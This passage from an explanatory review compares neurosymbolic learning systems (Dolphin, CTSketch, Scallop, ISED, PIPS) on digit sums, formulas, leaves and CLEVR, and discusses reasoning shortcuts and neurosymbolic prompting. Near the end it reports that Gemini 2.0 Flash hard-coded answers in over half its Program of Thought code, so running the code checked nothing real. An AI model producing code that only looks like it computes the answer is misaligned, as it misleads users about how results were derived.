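Dolphin avoids sampling by having the programmer write the program in steps. Naik and colleagues keep the symbols as ordinary Python objects on the computer's main processor and the probabilities as arrays on the graphics processor. To add fifteen digits, Dolphin combines the first two into a distribution over 19 possible totals, then adds the third digit to that, and so on. This takes fewer than 10,000 additions, whereas handling all the digits at once would involve 10¹⁵ combinations. The main processor does each addition once for a whole batch of 64 examples, and the graphics processor updates all their probabilities together. Training on fifteen-digit sums took 157 seconds, compared with 9,800 for ISED, which gives the headline speedup of 62 times. The speedup on handwritten formulas was about sixfold. The programmer must also choose how Dolphin combines probabilities.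 Simple adding and multiplying did better on sums by 72 points on average, while keeping only the few most likely derivations of each answer did better on formulas by 42. Dolphin does not support programs whose output varies from run to run, which probably rules out many calls to language models.

CTSketch also breaks the program up, but it replaces each piece with a compressed table. During training, it multiplies the network's probabilities through these tables, so it never has to run the program. When the program adds four digits, one table holds the sums of two digits and a second holds the sums of two such totals. Adding 1,024 digits takes ten layers, and the last table has 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns, or about 21 million entries. Choi and colleagues compress it into two tables of two columns each, with about 18,000 numbers in total. Almost nothing is lost, because a + b equals a ×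 1 + 1 × b, which two columns can store. Other programs compress less well. For formulas of up to seven symbols, the network failed to learn properly from a table compressed this far. With eight columns it reached 95% accuracy in 70 minutes, while with the uncompressed table it was still at around 80% after 90.

The last row of this table shows how often a network that reads 99% of single digits correctly would get every digit in the sum right.

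| Accuracy on sums (%) | 16 digits | 64 digits | 256 digits | 1,024 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTSketch | 83.84 | 47.14 | 7.76 | 2.73 |
| IndeCateR | 83.01 | 44.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| ISED | 73.50 | 1.50 | 0.64 | error |
| A-NeSI | 17.14 | 10.39 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| 99% digit reader | 85.15 | 52.56 | 7.63 | 0.003 |

Up to 64 digits, IndeCateR is nearly as good as CTSketch. At 1,024 digits, accuracy on the total is a poor measure because errors on different digits can cancel out. Accuracy on single digits is more informative. CTSketch reached 93.69% on that measure, which is impressive for a network supervised only by the sum of 1,024 images at a time, while A-NeSI reached 17.92%.

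The drawback is that a person has to split the program by hand, which Choi and colleagues concede may be impossible for complex tasks. They did not try to split GPT-4, and instead used a single table for each of the two tasks that call it. They got 74.55% on leaves, below ISED, and 69.78% on rooms, about a point above ISED.

### Later comparisons

*On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of combinations before training starts. For example, nine pairs of digits add up to 8. If the first image closely resembles one from another example whose total is 2, it is probably a 0, 1 or 2, which leaves only three pairs. This pruning improved ISED by up to 8%, Scallop by up to 48% and Dolphin by up to 53%. Aaditya and Mayur Naik both co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent test.

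Other groups have paid more attention to CTSketch. *Casper* (2026) compares it with Scallop, A-NeSI and DeepSoftLog, another logic-based system, on the same digit sums, and finds that it needs the least computation but loses some accuracy. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) objects to its more basic assumption that a program is shaped like a tree, with each symbol feeding into only one piece. That suits addition, but every cell of a Sudoku grid belongs to a row, a column and a box, so the 810 constraints on a nine-by-nine grid overlap. CTSketch treats them as independent, which can make its probabilities badly wrong.

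A network can still learn from inaccurate probabilities. CTSketch scored 92.50% at judging whether a completed nine-by-nine grid was valid, the best result in its paper. But the newer methods in *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, which multiply the compressed tables together instead of assuming independence, led to better learning on tasks with tightly interlocking constraints.

A-NeSI has also performed better elsewhere than ISED's results would suggest. In *DPNL*'s (2026) tests on multi-digit addition, A-NeSI needed about 0.03 seconds of reasoning per example, compared with 1.94 seconds for the approximate version of the paper's own method. No group outside Penn appears to have rerun ISED on the leaf and room tasks, where the ability to train through GPT-4 matters most.

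## Right answers from wrong symbols

ISED, Scallop and CTSketch learn from final answers, and nearly all of their published scores measure final answers too. A network can do well in training and on these scores while misreading its inputs, because a program often returns the same answer for several different sets of symbols.

### A network that reads every bit backwards

Suppose each image shows a 0 or a 1, and the program returns the XOR of the bits in two images, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Now take a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

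| True bits | Network's reading | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network misreads every bit but still gets every answer right. Its loss is as low as that of a network that reads every bit correctly, so training can't distinguish between the two. More examples would not help, because the table already covers every case.

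Addition is safer because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets 2 − (a + b) instead of a + b, which is wrong whenever the bits match. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) shows that addition can still go wrong if there are too few training examples. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both totals right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

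Researchers had noticed such cases since at least 2018. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues were the first to analyze these "reasoning shortcuts" systematically, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), and found them hard to prevent.

The 2026 overview gives a higher-stakes example, in which a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light but its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights. The car still stops at the right times, but for the wrong reason. If someone then installs the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on with people in the road. The same mistake would undermine a certificate. A correct proof that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian would not cover the pedestrians it reports as red lights.

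### Labels, extra rules and warnings

The direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025), most neurosymbolic frameworks learn only from the final answer, although DomiKnowS can compute a separate loss for each symbol. Labels are expensive, so *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled example per symbol. For XOR, a single image labelled 0 ought to settle which images mean 0 and which mean 1. Real images are harder, and in the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, neither full labelling nor a few labelled examples per symbol removed every shortcut from a set of dashcam images.

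Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe a procedure that checks whether a set of rules permits only the intended reading, and adds rules if it doesn't. They prove that shortcuts remain if swapping two values turns one valid reading into another, as happens with XOR. The check can take a very long time on large problems, and some tasks, such as addition, would become different tasks if rules were added. Background knowledge about how the symbols relate to each other can also help, but *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that it does so only where it resolves an ambiguity left by the answers.

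A method called bears is meant only to warn users about unreliable symbols. It trains five to ten networks and pushes them towards different readings that all give the right answers. On XOR, some networks would read the bits correctly and others would swap 0 and 1, so their average prediction would give each value a probability close to 50%. This warning is useful and requires no labels for the symbols.

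### Prompting instead of training

In their 2025 position paper, Stein and colleagues argue that people should mostly stop training networks through programs, and propose neurosymbolic prompting instead. A large pretrained model receives an image with a short prompt and a few examples, and names the digit or the shape of the leaf. An ordinary program then computes the answer from these symbols, as before.

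They compared the two approaches on five datasets. CLUTRR consists of short texts about families, with questions about how two people are related, and CLEVR consists of questions about pictures of coloured geometric objects. Accuracy in the table is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | Training's reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five digits | 0.975 (Scallop) | 0.860 (GPT-4o) | +0.11 |
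| Handwritten formulas | 0.966 (Scallop) | 0.710 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +0.25 |
| Leaves | 0.823 (ISED) | 0.509 (GPT-4o) | +0.31 |
| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 0.400 (Scallop) | 0.790 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.39 |
| CLEVR | 0.750 (Scallop) | 0.900 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.15 |

Stein and colleagues argue against training in their position paper, but training won on three of the five tasks. The gap on digit sums overstates the difference in reading digits, since one misread digit usually makes the total wrong. An accuracy of 0.860 on five digits corresponds to reading about 97% of digits correctly, and 0.975 to about 99.5%. To save money, Stein and colleagues tried GPT-4o on only two tasks. It was the best prompted model on both, so prompting might have done better on the other tasks too. Among the trained systems, ISED scored 0.023 on formulas, against 97.34% in its own paper, and Stein and colleagues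 do not explain the difference. This does not affect the comparison, because Scallop's score on formulas was high.

The argument is stronger on scale. As the Qwen models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 0.075 to 0.790 on digit sums and from 0.250 to 0.900 on CLEVR. If that continues, training a special network for each task will bring less and less benefit. The trend was uneven, though. The largest InternVL model got every formula wrong, while a version half its size got 14% right.

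### Ambiguous digits and noisy images

Stein and colleagues argue that trained networks were still ahead on some tasks partly because they pick up peculiarities of the dataset. In one example, the last of five digits looks like a 1 but the dataset labels it 2. Gemini read it as a 1 and got the total wrong, while Scallop's network read it as a 2. Stein and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorised the image, which would require the same image to have been in the training data. The network may instead have learned from many examples how these writers form a 2, which is arguably part of the task.

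The noise test is better evidence. Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise to the images, too little to make them hard for a person to see. On formulas and leaves, the trained systems lost 0.21 and 0.11 in accuracy, while the prompted model lost 0.06 on each. The trained systems stayed ahead on both, though by less than before. On digit sums, the noise put prompting ahead. Engineers often train on noisy copies of images to prevent this kind of fragility, but the comparison doesn't include systems trained that way.

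### Symbols that are not in the picture

The other reason concerns the programs. Stein and colleagues use "symbol hallucination" for predicted symbols that are not in the input but lead to the right answer. This includes reasoning shortcuts, and also cases where the program is flawed and only a wrong symbol can produce the right answer. (The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes symbol hallucination as a fault of prompted language models, but the Penn group measured it in trained networks.)

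One CLUTRR question shows how a flawed program can lead to a right answer from wrong symbols. The prompted model extracted the correct family relationships from the text, but the program couldn't deduce the answer from them. Scallop's network produced the false fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, yet the program returned the right answer.

To measure how common this is, Stein and colleagues counted how often Scallop's network had found the true symbols on questions that Scallop answered correctly and Gemini did not. The share was 0.00 on CLUTRR, 0.16 on leaves and 0.14 on CLEVR. Most of training's advantage on these questions therefore came from correct answers that Scallop derived from wrong symbols.

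But they chose these questions because prompting had failed on them, which biases the result. When the prompted model finds the true symbols and the program still returns a wrong answer, a trained network can answer correctly only by getting some symbol wrong. Choosing prompting's failures selects for these cases, so the figures do not show how often the network reached right answers from wrong symbols overall. Measuring that would require the same count on questions that both methods answered correctly.

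The bias matters less for leaves, because the selected cases are a large share of the total. Scallop classified 81.1% of leaves correctly and Gemini 40.5%, so at least half of Scallop's correct answers were on leaves that Gemini misclassified.

### Ten people look at leaves

The leaf dataset has no labels for margin, shape or texture, so Stein and colleagues hired ten people online to judge these properties. For each property, they chose 15 leaves on which Scallop and Gemini disagreed, all from the same selected cases. The participants saw a description of the property and said whether Scallop's prediction was correct. They took a little over six minutes on average to answer 45 questions, or about eight seconds each.

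| | Margin | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that called Scallop's prediction wrong | 58.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between participants | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The texture result is therefore almost useless for judging Scallop, since the participants couldn't agree on the leaves' texture. Stein and colleagues sensibly conclude that people can't reliably judge texture from these photographs. Agreement on margin and shape was better but still modest, and 15 leaves is a small sample.

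The paper does not explain how these judgements produced the 0.16 in the earlier count. Multiplying the shares judged right for margin and shape gives 0.412 × 0.400 = 0.165, which may be the source. If so, the figure leaves out texture and assumes that mistakes about margin and shape are independent.

A predicted feature can be correct for the species even when the photograph does not show it. In one photograph, the leaf is folded and looks oblong, as Gemini said. Scallop's network called it elliptical, which is the correct shape for that species. A network might make such predictions by recognising the species from other clues and then giving whichever features lead the decision tree to that species. A botanist who checked the features would then learn little about how the network had recognised the leaf.

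Prompting avoids this problem, because nobody has adjusted the model to suit the program. The model still makes mistakes, but they are easier to find. When Gemini wrongly answered "rubber" to a CLEVR question, the list of symbols showed that it had misidentified the material of a green cylinder.

### Where training survives

Stein and colleagues still expect that fine-tuning a pretrained model, which means training it further on the task, will often work better than prompting alone. They concede that training may be necessary in specialised fields that the original training data barely covered, where they also recommend fine-tuning. They also see a use for small specialised networks, perhaps made by compressing a larger model, where computing power is limited.

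With these concessions, the paper claims only that people should rarely train the network from scratch, which is much easier to defend. But fine-tuning on final answers could bring reasoning shortcuts back, as the paper acknowledges. Hospital records, the kind of data that the group's ARPA-H award concerns, may well come from one of the fields where prompting isn't enough.

### A program for each question

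Neurosymbolic prompting still needs a person to choose the symbols and write the program. The group's next system, PIPS (Per-Instance Program Synthesis), uses a language model for both and generates a new program for every question.

The model first rates its chances of solving the question with code, on ten criteria such as how easily it could express the solution as a simple program. From these ratings, PIPS chooses between code and chain of thought, in which the model reasons in ordinary text. If it chooses code, the model extracts the relevant symbols as structured data and writes a program that takes them as input. An evaluator, made up of a language model and a Python interpreter, then looks for faults, and the model revises the symbols or the program. This repeats until the evaluator finds no fault or the model reaches the revision limit. If it reaches the limit, PIPS uses the last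 program.

The baseline was Program of Thought, which asks a model to write a program and then runs it. On tasks suited to code, Stein and colleagues found that over half of the programs Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote this way hard-coded the answer. In one program, the model counted a picture's objects in the code comments, set two variables to 2 and 1, and added them. The total was wrong, and running the code checked only the addition.

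PIPS cut the number of flawed programs on these tasks by 65.1%. Like SQRL, PIPS optimises for the criteria the researchers use to score it, so accuracy is the better test. The paper reports the harmonic mean over 30 tasks, which gives the most weight to the lowest-scoring tasks. The last column gives the change in the ordinary average, calculated from the paper's results for each task.

| Model | Program of Thought | PIPS | Gain (points) | Gain in ordinary average |
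|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5% | 20.1% | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.7% | 30.5% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 34.0% | 39.7% | 5.7 | 5.2 |

PIPS raised accuracy by only 5.2 points on questions where it removed a hard-coded answer, compared with 20.0 points where it fixed a syntax error. The main benefit of removing hard-coded answers is that the program then does some of the computation, which a reader can inspect.

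Both papers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on leaves, CLUTRR and CLEVR, so their results can be roughly compared, although the test questions may differ. The model scored 76.0% on CLUTRR and 76.5% on CLEVR with a program written by people, but 50.6% and 68.8% with PIPS, so a good program written in advance evidently helps. On leaves, however, PIPS never used a substantial program and scored 60.2%, against 40.5% when the model's symbols went through the decision tree. Making the model describe a leaf in three words seems to have discarded information it could have used.

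### Well-formed programs that are still wrong

PIPS mostly checks a program's form, such as whether it uses its input and returns the right type of value. The evaluator also checks for bugs and badly extracted symbols, but it relies partly on a language model, which can miss them.

In one of the paper's own successes, the question asks for the colour of a tiny shiny object behind a big ball, where the ball is to the right of a big metal cube. The extracted data gives each object's horizontal position but not its depth, so the program treats "behind" as "further right". It then picks the big ball nearest to the cube, but that ball is on the wrong side, at 1.5 when the cube is at 5.0. The program still returns "brown", the correct colour, because the scene contains only one small metal ball. This is much like a reasoning shortcut, except that the mistake is in the program as well as in the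 symbols. Anyone who reads the code can find the mistake, but PIPS writes a new program for each question, so few users will read them all.

Verifying a program requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do for every permitted input. PIPS is designed for questions that come without one. When a specification exists, software can check a model's program against it, as Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis did in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026). In four areas of program synthesis, conventional symbolic tools matched or beat GPT-5 and were faster.

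Language models have become much better at writing code since the Penn experiments, which used models from 2024 and 2025. But better code does not help if the symbols are wrong, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that PIPS does not guarantee that it extracts them faithfully. Better vision would help only up to a point, because a model cannot read details that a photograph doesn't show. In the position paper, Stein and colleagues found that many of prompting's errors on leaf photographs involved features that are very hard to make out, such as whether an edge is smooth or finely toothed.
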